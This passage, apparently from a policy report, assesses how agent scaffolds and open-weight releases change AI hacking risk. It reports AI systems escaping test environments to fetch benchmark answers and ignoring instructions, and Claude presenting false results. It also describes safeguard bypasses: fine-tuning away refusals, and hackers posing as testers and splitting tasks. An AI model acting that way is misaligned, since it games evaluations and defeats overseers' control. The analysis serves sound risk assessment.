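Two of the zeros came from Claude Code and MAPTA refusing the job, although ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying models without any refusals. (Incalmo got stuck at an early stage.) The researchers suspect that the scaffold and its prompts made the difference. A scaffold can therefore affect whether a model's safeguards work, as well as how capable the model is.

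The advantage disappeared on Cybench, a collection of security puzzles, each set in a small, deliberately vulnerable system. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They think ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep track of work on a large network but doesn't add to its knowledge of security.

These results come from too few runs for a statistical test. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Commercial tests also usually take longer, one or two weeks.

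### Comparisons in other fields

Several research groups have run the same experiment on other kinds of work, which shows whether ARTEMIS is a special case.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five scaffolds running GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 mostly technical jobs that an agent carries out by typing commands. It then tested other models in the simplest scaffold, which had a single tool for running commands.

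Princeton University's leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard* ranks agents on a task outside security and ordinary software work. An agent receives the code behind a published scientific paper and has to install everything, run it and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.3% in a general-purpose scaffold and 42.2% in one made for the test, according to the leaderboard's page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. In Claude Code it scored 77.8%, or 95.5% after people corrected grading errors, and Princeton declared the test solved.

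*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that scaffolds added much less. It tested two Chinese models in three popular open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench 2.

| Test | One model, several scaffolds | One scaffold, several models |
|---|---|---|
| University network (points) | 19.4 to 53.2 (GPT-5, three scaffolds that found anything) | 19.4 to 23.6 (CyAgent, two models) |
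| Cybench | 45.9% to 48.6% (GPT-5, two scaffolds) | 22.5% to 55% (CyAgent, six models) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 47.2% to 77.0% (GPT-5.4, five scaffolds) | 36.5% to 69.7% (command-only scaffold, four models) |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 33.3% to 77.8% (Opus 4.5, three scaffolds) | 42.2% to 77.8% (Claude Code, four models) |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | 38% to 46% (MiniMax M2.5, three scaffolds) | 38% to 48% (Goose, two models) |

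The width of these ranges depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers included. A single weak model widens the range in the right-hand column, and a single poor scaffold widens the one in the left-hand column, so the table can't show whether models or scaffolds matter more in general. It does show that the choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model, and that the scaffold's effect varies enormously from test to test, even between two hacking tests that use the same model.

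### Why the results differ

One reason is the fit between model and scaffold. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, a 2026 paper on how scaffolds change over time, mentions reports that developers train some models for use with particular scaffolds. In *AgencyBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's own scaffold than in a general one. On CORE-Bench, however, the older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% in *Claude Code*, according to Princeton's page on that scaffold, while the leaderboard lists a run of the same model in another scaffold at 51.1%. Claude Code may therefore have lowered Opus 4.1's score, even though it nearly doubled its successor's.

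A good fit doesn't always help, though. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", roughly how long a job it can complete, measured in human working time. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct, a plain loop much like Auto-GPT's, and GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's own scaffold. METR pointed out that companies design these products for a person who checks in regularly, whereas its tests run without one.

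Newer models also seem to need less help with basic steps. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models given the Incalmo toolkit fully took over 5 of 10 simulated networks and part of 4 others. Without it, they had failed almost completely. By January 2026 Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 could do some of this with standard tools. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's account of how the model recognised a publicly known flaw and wrote the code to exploit it without looking anything up. According to Anthropic, the toolkit had supplied that step ready-made for the older model.

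The gap between scaffolds narrows similarly in ordinary software repair. On the SWE-bench family of tests, in which agents fix real bugs, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected results for GPT-4o that ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%. But scores bunch together when a test becomes easy. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on the harder SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Some of the apparent decline in the value of scaffolds may therefore come from old tests that have become easy.

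*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested whether better models depend less on their scaffolds. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds and predicted in advance that the strongest would vary least. This was broadly true on GAIA's easiest questions. On the middle level, however, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model tested, scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in a scaffold that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. This 28-point gap was the largest in the study. The Google and OpenAI models gained little or nothing measurable from the same division of labour. The comparison is imperfect because the ReAct version also had different web search tools, and the 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault.

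Extra structure is more obviously useful for long jobs. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) observes that scaffolds for programmers usually organise one bounded session and do little to carry decisions and test results into later ones. Its system adds a layer for software projects that last several days. ARTEMIS does something similar with its summaries and new sessions, which probably explains why it helped on a network of 8,000 machines but not on single puzzles.

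A scaffold that keeps working also uses more computing power, which alone improves results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated attacks in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used on an attempt improved performance by about the same amount, and the institute saw no levelling off.

Scaffolds may differ more in how many tokens they use than in how many tasks they solve. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although the two solved a similar share of tasks. Part of that gap probably comes from how the two programs count tokens, because Goose's figure works out to only about 750 a step, which seems low when each step normally resends the instructions and history. Even a much smaller gap would matter to an attacker with thousands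 of targets.

A scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without changing how many it solves. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found this pattern across several benchmarks. It also measured how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on a web browsing test, though the second estimate was very uncertain. Small samples make the effect of a scaffold harder to judge. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold shifted each of three models' results by three or four of 15 customer-service tasks, but no single shift was statistically significant.

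### The estimate by Davidson and colleagues

The best-known early estimate of such gains predates nearly all of these experiments. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results for five kinds of additions to a finished model: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and extra training data produced for the purpose. To compare them, they asked how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If *P(C)* is the score of a model trained with computing power *C*, and *P⁺(C)* is its score with the addition, the gain is the number *k* for which

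*P(kC) = P⁺(C)*

For most of the additions, *k* was above 5, and for some it was above 20. The additions that needed further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The researchers concluded that regulators would find these gains hard to control because so many people could produce them.

Later work has mostly changed how to interpret *k*. Davidson and colleagues compared results from other people's papers, while newer studies keep the model fixed and change the scaffold. They show that a scaffold has no single *k*, because its value depends on the model, the job and what it replaces, and can even be negative. Developers have also moved some of the additions into training, so current models can already use tools and plan. The warning about control has held up better than the numbers, especially now that people can have a model do much of the work of building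 a scaffold.

### Models that write scaffolds

A basic scaffold is a small program. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, ends with a minimal working scaffold of 90 lines. A current model can easily write one that basic, so the important question is whether it can write a good one.

Lin, Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4. They started from the command-only scaffold, which solved 69.7% of Terminal-Bench 2, and repeated the following cycle ten times:

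1. The agent attempted all 89 tasks, at least twice each.
2. A second copy of the model read the records and wrote a report on why each task had succeeded or failed.
3. A third copy edited the scaffold's files, including its tools, memory and prompts, and recorded which tasks it expected each edit to fix or break.
4. The next round checked these predictions, and the software undid edits that hadn't worked.

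After about 32 hours the score was 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's own Codex. The model was much better at predicting what an edit would fix than what it would break. People built the surrounding system and barred the model from changing the tests or switching to a stronger model, but they didn't direct the edits.

The improvement was partly specific to the test. The cycle used the same 89 tasks to improve the scaffold and to score it. When the researchers ran the finished scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks not used in the cycle, it solved only two more tasks than the original (75.6% against 75.2%), though it used 12% fewer tokens. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a similar search by a coding agent and applies it to classifying texts, solving mathematical problems and programming.

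These experiments involved software repair rather than hacking, but nothing in the method is specific to software repair. Ten rounds took at least 1,780 task attempts, which is too many for a casual user but easily manageable for an organised group. An attacker would also need a set of practice targets and a reliable way to tell whether each attempt had succeeded.

### From a higher score to marginal risk

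Lin, Jones and colleagues published ARTEMIS partly because they think it adds little risk, given what others have released and how easily people can build such tools. Marginal risk depends on the best alternative, so Codex, which was also free, is a better baseline than CyAgent. ARTEMIS nearly tripled GPT-5's score compared with CyAgent, but the gain over Codex was 14.6 points.

Even those points overstate what an attacker gets, because the score rewards a long list of varied findings and an intruder may need only one way in. By that measure, the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS did no better than Codex, since each found two critical flaws. CyAgent with the same model found none. This is a weak result because there were so few runs, but it shows how a large difference on a benchmark can shrink when the test is whether someone can break in.

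The value of a scaffold also depends on the user's skill, and a novice may gain an ability they never had. The best evidence on novices comes from *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND. The researchers first gave people eight hours to work on a set of hacking puzzles with chatbots from August 2025, and found no statistically significant benefit from the chatbots. They then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code with Anthropic's 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions and a person to step in when a program hung.

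The RAND comparison changed the model and the scaffold together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But it does show how good the substitutes had become by April 2026. Anyone can buy Claude Code, which had refused the university test less than a year earlier. However, the puzzles had no defenders, and RAND notes that AI may be helping defenders as well.

Models have also improved since the ARTEMIS test. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the hacking ability of leading models was doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and two newer models then exceeded that trend. The 14.6 points apply to GPT-5. The figure for a current model could be smaller if the model plans well unaided, or larger if it makes better use of sub-agents and long sessions.

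If a model can write a decent scaffold in a day or two, withholding a published one delays a capable attacker by about that long. This supports publication, but the argument doesn't hold for every kind of attacker. Thousands of people installed ARTEX when they could have asked a model to build something like it, presumably because a finished program is less trouble. The scaffold from the GPT-5.4 experiment also helped cheaper models most. On Terminal-Bench 2 it raised DeepSeek's V4 Flash from 51.7% to 61.8%, while GPT-5.4 at two settings it hadn't been tuned for gained only 2.3 points. If the same pattern holds for hacking, a well-made public scaffold adds most for people who use cheap models with downloadable weights, where no provider can refuse them. The FBI found that attackers ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek's Flash models.

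## gpt-oss, Kimi and GLM: what open weights add

A company that publishes a model's weights gives away the part of an agent that is hardest to replace. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in August 2025, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI did it with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in the second half of 2026. All three companies knew that such models might help hackers. As precautions, OpenAI estimated the worst case in advance, Z.ai gave security partners access first, and Moonshot left some material out of the training data.

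### How weights differ from scaffolds

A current model can write a scaffold, but very few organisations can train a leading model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that even an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing power couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

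Outsiders can copy and alter a model whose weights are published, but they can't reproduce it without the training data. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot released the weights and code of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, but kept the training data. Someone who can't get one company's weights therefore usually has to wait until another company releases a similar model. Withholding weights thus has more effect than withholding a scaffold, at least until a competitor catches up.

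A model's safety training is also stored in its weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them with further training. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's refusals, and that people who adapt a model for ordinary work sometimes weaken its refusals by accident. Most users wouldn't know how to remove the safeguards on purpose, but one skilled team can do it and publish the altered copy for everyone else.

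No publisher can recall weights or a scaffold, but only published weights let users run the model without a provider. According to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for hacking or work on biological weapons, and it can shut down accounts. Nobody screens requests to a copy of GLM-5.3 on a private machine or can cut off its user.

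### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this a poor guide to the danger, since a determined attacker would retrain the model first. So they played the attacker themselves, in a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning, on the larger of the two gpt-oss models:

1. They rewarded the model in training for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general ability stayed about the same.
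2. To raise its ability in biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material.
3. To raise its ability in hacking, they trained a version on 264 security puzzles, with a command line, common security tools and web access. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.
4. They compared the results with o3, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

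OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model counts, under its rules, as significantly increasing existing risks of severe harm. If the altered gpt-oss stayed below o3, it was presumably below that level too. The other open-weight models were the baseline for marginal risk, the risk added by releasing gpt-oss, because attackers could already download them.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own tests except one, where it was one point ahead. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests another open model already scored close to the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could do in biology with open models.

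The hacking training helped very little. The model improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3. Every model failed completely on five simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker who searches published code at home, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

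The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was small, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. The study may have overstated that risk, because the researchers didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way. If retrained, those models could probably do more harm than their scores showed, so gpt-oss's lead was probably smaller than it appeared.

Other limits, above all the scaffold, may instead have lowered the scores. The agents had a simple set-up with a browser or a command line. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a scaffold with sub-agents and a better record of its progress might have raised the scores. They tried having the model propose several next steps and choose the best, but neither this nor their other additions raised the scores by more than four percentage points. Most failures in the hacking tests came from bad time management, misused tools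 and giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security. A scaffold like ARTEMIS addresses such problems. It might not have helped gpt-oss much, but the study can't rule out a larger gain.

The estimate was therefore reasonable for August 2025 and the scaffolds OpenAI tried. The researchers expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

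Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights in early November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately reduced the model's offensive ability. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, it did so by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training. Moonshot then ran its own test of how well several models exploit real software flaws:

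| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts and never released | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to increase. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A developer that wants to sell a model to programmers can hardly leave programming out of its training data, even if it leaves out texts about cyberattacks.

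Whether 81% is a success depends on the baseline. The release adds almost 48 points over Kimi K3, but on this test it adds nothing over DeepSeek's model, which was already available. The uncut version would have added about 5 points over DeepSeek's. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and by its own figures it succeeded. But Moonshot chose the test and ran it on both its own model and its competitor's.

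It is less clear how long the cuts will remain effective. Tse and colleagues consider removing dangerous material from training data one of the most durable protections for open weights, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. The evidence they cite comes from pre-training, the first and largest stage. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts presumably affected only that added training. Someone with enough money and skill could try to supply what was left out, much as OpenAI did with its 264 puzzles.

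OpenAI had also reduced the biology material in gpt-oss's pre-training by roughly halving several datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect. After similar further training, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had received the full data. This suggests that mild cuts achieve little, but it doesn't refute the evidence for filtering, because halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing it.

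An agent can also get around missing knowledge more easily than a chatbot. Tse and colleagues point out that a model trained on filtered data may still use dangerous information that a search tool retrieves. The developer who filtered the data doesn't control the search tool, because it is part of the scaffold.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai (Zhipu in China) announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the figures from Z.ai's own documentation. The score for finding flaws rose only modestly, from 77.2 for GLM-5.2 to 84.5, slightly ahead of leading closed models. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, though the best closed models were still better at this.

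The release went in stages:

1. Researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies tried the model on real software. They confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), and rated more than 1,000 of them as medium or high risk.
2. At the announcement, only trusted partners had access to the model. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.ai also launched a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws.
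3. Access then widened to more users through Z.ai's own servers.
4. On 28 August, after two extra weeks of safety evaluation, Z.ai published the weights.

*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no case before GLM-5.3 in which a Chinese developer had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons. The two-week delay gave some defenders a head start in finding flaws, but it left very little time to repair them, especially since every user of the software then has to install the update.

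Staging the release also did nothing to strengthen the safeguards in the version that everyone eventually received. Z.ai described three layers of protection: it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The first two run on Z.ai's servers, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the third. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's models with their safeguards on. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model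 for hacking, so Anthropic isn't the only source for the claim about its hacking ability.

The licence adds a narrow safeguard. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), an organisation needs a security review only if it has annual revenue above $10 billion and wants to offer the model to others as a service. That covers the largest cloud companies, which are also the easiest to hold to a contract, but exempts smaller hosts and private users.

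The security company Irregular later ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

Evidence from real attacks is thin. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found no serious attack publicly linked to the model by 6 October, more than five weeks after its release. Lambert took this as a point against banning open models. It counts against the most alarming predictions, but five weeks is short, and when a model runs on a private machine, no provider has records that could link it to an attack. GLM-5.3 is also hard to run because it needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to Cornelißen, far more than an ordinary computer has.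 The attackers behind ARTEX mostly chose cheaper models.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework for deciding whether and how to release such weights. Since Z.ai helped to write it, its favourable account of the GLM-5.3 release isn't an outside judgement. The framework has developers consider four things together:

- Deployment environment. Where will people use the model, and what oversight is there? With open weights, the answer may be a hospital, a bank or a private machine with no oversight at all.
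- Threat source. Who or what could cause harm? Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. A closed service can admit some and exclude others, but published weights reach all of them at once.
- Enabling capability. What can the model do at worst? For open weights, this means what a well-resourced actor could get out of it after further training, which is what OpenAI tried to measure with gpt-oss.
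- Societal resilience. How well can society prevent the harm or recover from it? The answer depends on such things as computer security and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and the same model may be acceptable in one year and too dangerous in another.

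Nobody can measure the four on a common scale. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and don't propose a separate test for each. Two developers could follow the framework honestly and reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and each would have a commercial reason to be optimistic about resilience.

The judgement then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Release |
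|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even if others remove the safeguards | Full publication of the weights, with documentation |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protective measures | In stages, to vetted users, or through the developer's own service |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example for cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspended until a new assessment |

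The yellow zone is hard to apply to open weights because most of its protective measures end when the company publishes the weights. A staged release is useful if the developer learns something at each stage and is willing to stop. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 to selected partners and, two weeks later, to everyone. By the framework's standard, Z.ai would have needed good reason to think the risk acceptable with the safeguards removed, and a testing period alone doesn't show that it had one. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, the only option under the framework is to leave the problem to hosting sites, defenders and others who deal with the consequences.

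Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training, model design, tool use, agent abilities or form of release. This is sensible because a safety result for a chatbot is weak evidence about the same model with a command line. But once the weights are public, other people can make the change. Someone may publish a better scaffold a year later, and the model's developer may not know. A new test would help defenders and inform the next release, but it couldn't undo the earlier release. To account for this, developers would have to test with the best scaffolds available before publication and leave a safety margin for better ones.

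### Why the framework leaves out loss of control

The framework covers misuse and accidents but deliberately leaves out loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. The reason it gives is that there is no substantial evidence that open weights make this worse than closed ones do. (The red lines it borrows from an earlier framework do include loss of control.)

Recent incidents are consistent with that reason. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some of Irregular's tests. But agents built on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also broken out of test environments that summer, so openness wasn't the cause.

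The risk depends on whether anyone can stop a misbehaving model as well as on how often it misbehaves. A provider can correct or switch off a closed model for all its users. By the framework's own account, flaws in an open model can persist in thousands of applications because nobody can force people to install a correction. A tendency to escape supervision would persist in the same way. An agent like Automaton would be much harder to shut down if it ran on open weights at many hosts. There may be no evidence yet that this has happened, but the mechanism is clear enough that leaving out loss of control seems premature. Tse and colleagues say they will add it if evidence shows that open release increases it.

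### Small steps and a large total

As with scaffolds, a series of releases can each add little marginal risk and still add up to a large total.

In about ten weeks in the summer of 2026, the best open-weight score on ExploitBench rose by 30 points. GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3 32% in a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Z.ai, which develops GLM, reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 agrees with the official one, so the comparison is probably fair. CAISI called the Kimi K3 results preliminary because they came from a small set of tests.

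Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI and Tse and colleagues both accept the objection. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering the absolute risk alongside the marginal one, and Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative trend from time to time. Neither proposal settles who should add up the risk. Each developer can reasonably say that it is responsible only for its own model. One remedy would be to fix the baseline at a certain date, so that a company releasing a model in December would have to count the risk added by every release since January. An outside body would have to maintain the baseline, because no developer has a reason to adopt one that makes its own release look worse.

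Moonshot's approach suggests another remedy, which is for every developer to keep its model less dangerous than the most dangerous open model already available. The steps would then all be zero, and so would their sum. But a single company that exceeds this limit raises it for everyone else. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81% score looked restrained only because DeepSeek had already reached 85.7%.

The main reply to the objection is that the same releases also help defenders. When Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, investigated a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. It used GLM-5.2 instead (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Defenders often have to ask the same questions as attackers, so a provider that refuses both can leave defenders worse off.

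But defenders don't always need public weights. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its closed Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Z.ai's partners found 2,436 flaws before the public could download GLM-5.3. Publishing the weights also helps defenders whom no company selected. Saxe complains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers gained open models nearly as good as Mythos just when most defenders were shut out of it. That complaint supports wider access to closed models at least as much as it supports open weights.

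Whether defenders gain more than attackers also depends on speed. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and judging by the records of ARTEX attacks, such flaws are plentiful. Tse and colleagues accept that open weights reduce the overall risk only if defences spread faster than the dangerous abilities do.

A second reply is that open models help prevent a mass concentration of power, which Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers the clearest argument for them. Measuring marginal risk can't refute this argument, because someone may accept a somewhat higher risk of cyberattacks to keep a few companies from deciding who gets to use AI. Open weights let universities, small companies and governments run a strong model on their own terms, and a provider can't cut them off. But they spread power less than the word "open" suggests when only well-equipped organisations can run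 the largest models and only a handful of companies can make them.

### How far open models lag behind

Open models match the abilities of the best closed models some months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) judged the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

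In later estimates, by contrast, the gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity than on general benchmarks. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

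| Estimate | Overall | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 (GLM-5.2) | 6 months | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | – | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | – | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 months | – |

The estimates use different tests, so they can't show whether the lag in cybersecurity grew during the autumn. An average can also hide a large gap on one type of task. In the joint evaluation, Kimi K3 took control in none of 41 tasks that involved flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded in an average of 20.

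For an attacker, the practical lag is probably shorter than these figures. The evaluators switched off the safeguards of the American closed models to measure their full ability, but the public gets them with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the same evaluation. An attacker may find a slightly weaker model that complies more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

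The lag gives a rough measure of what a provider's control is worth when a scaffold accepts either kind of model. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a lag of *L* months puts the best closed model ahead of the best open one by a factor of

*2^(L / 4.7)*

which is about 1.8 for a lag of four months and 2.8 for seven. An attacker whom every closed provider turns away would lose roughly half to two thirds of the ability available at the frontier, and would get it back by waiting. The estimate is crude, because newer models have exceeded the trend and ability doesn't translate directly into successful attacks.

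The lag also matters to people who publish scaffolds. On CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 had roughly matched Opus 4.6's hacking ability by June, so a free scaffold with downloaded weights could probably solve much the same puzzles as Claude Code did in the RAND study, without any provider's consent. Publishers can estimate what a scaffold will let people do with open weights in half a year by testing it with the best closed model today.

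Running a large model privately is still difficult, which protects many potential victims from unskilled attackers. Saxe expects black-market sellers to remove that obstacle by hosting open models and supplying scaffolds for them. Their buyers would again depend on a provider, but one that is unlikely to screen requests for signs of hacking.

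## Anthropic and OpenAI: companies that control access and run agents themselves

A company that provides a closed model can refuse an agent's requests, close the user's account or raise the price, even if it didn't help write the scaffold. Anthropic has done all three. Anthropic and OpenAI also decide which security professionals get looser safeguards, and both run their own agents. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

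### The espionage campaign that used Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group of hackers was using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had about 30 targets and got into a handful of them.

The hackers had built a private framework around Claude Code. It divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and kept a record of the results, so an attack could continue over several days. Most of the tools it used were ordinary open-source security programs.

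Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the first break-in and the choice of data to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic based its estimate on the pattern of requests in its records. Those records don't include anything the hackers did without Claude, so the human share may have been larger.

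Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The hackers got around this by claiming to work for security firms running defensive tests, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic's systems eventually detected the campaign because it went on for so long. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

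The framework was private, so no code host could have taken it down, and the hackers still had it after the bans. They could have connected it to another model, but open models were well behind the best closed ones in hacking at the time, so losing Claude probably set the hackers back for a while. Claude itself sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

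### What Anthropic can see

The campaign was an extreme case. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked more broadly at 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

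That rise is hard to interpret. The score measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded. The 832 accounts were also only some of those Anthropic banned, chosen because it knew enough about what their users had done. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. If Anthropic got better at recognising serious attackers, their share of the bans would rise even if the attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

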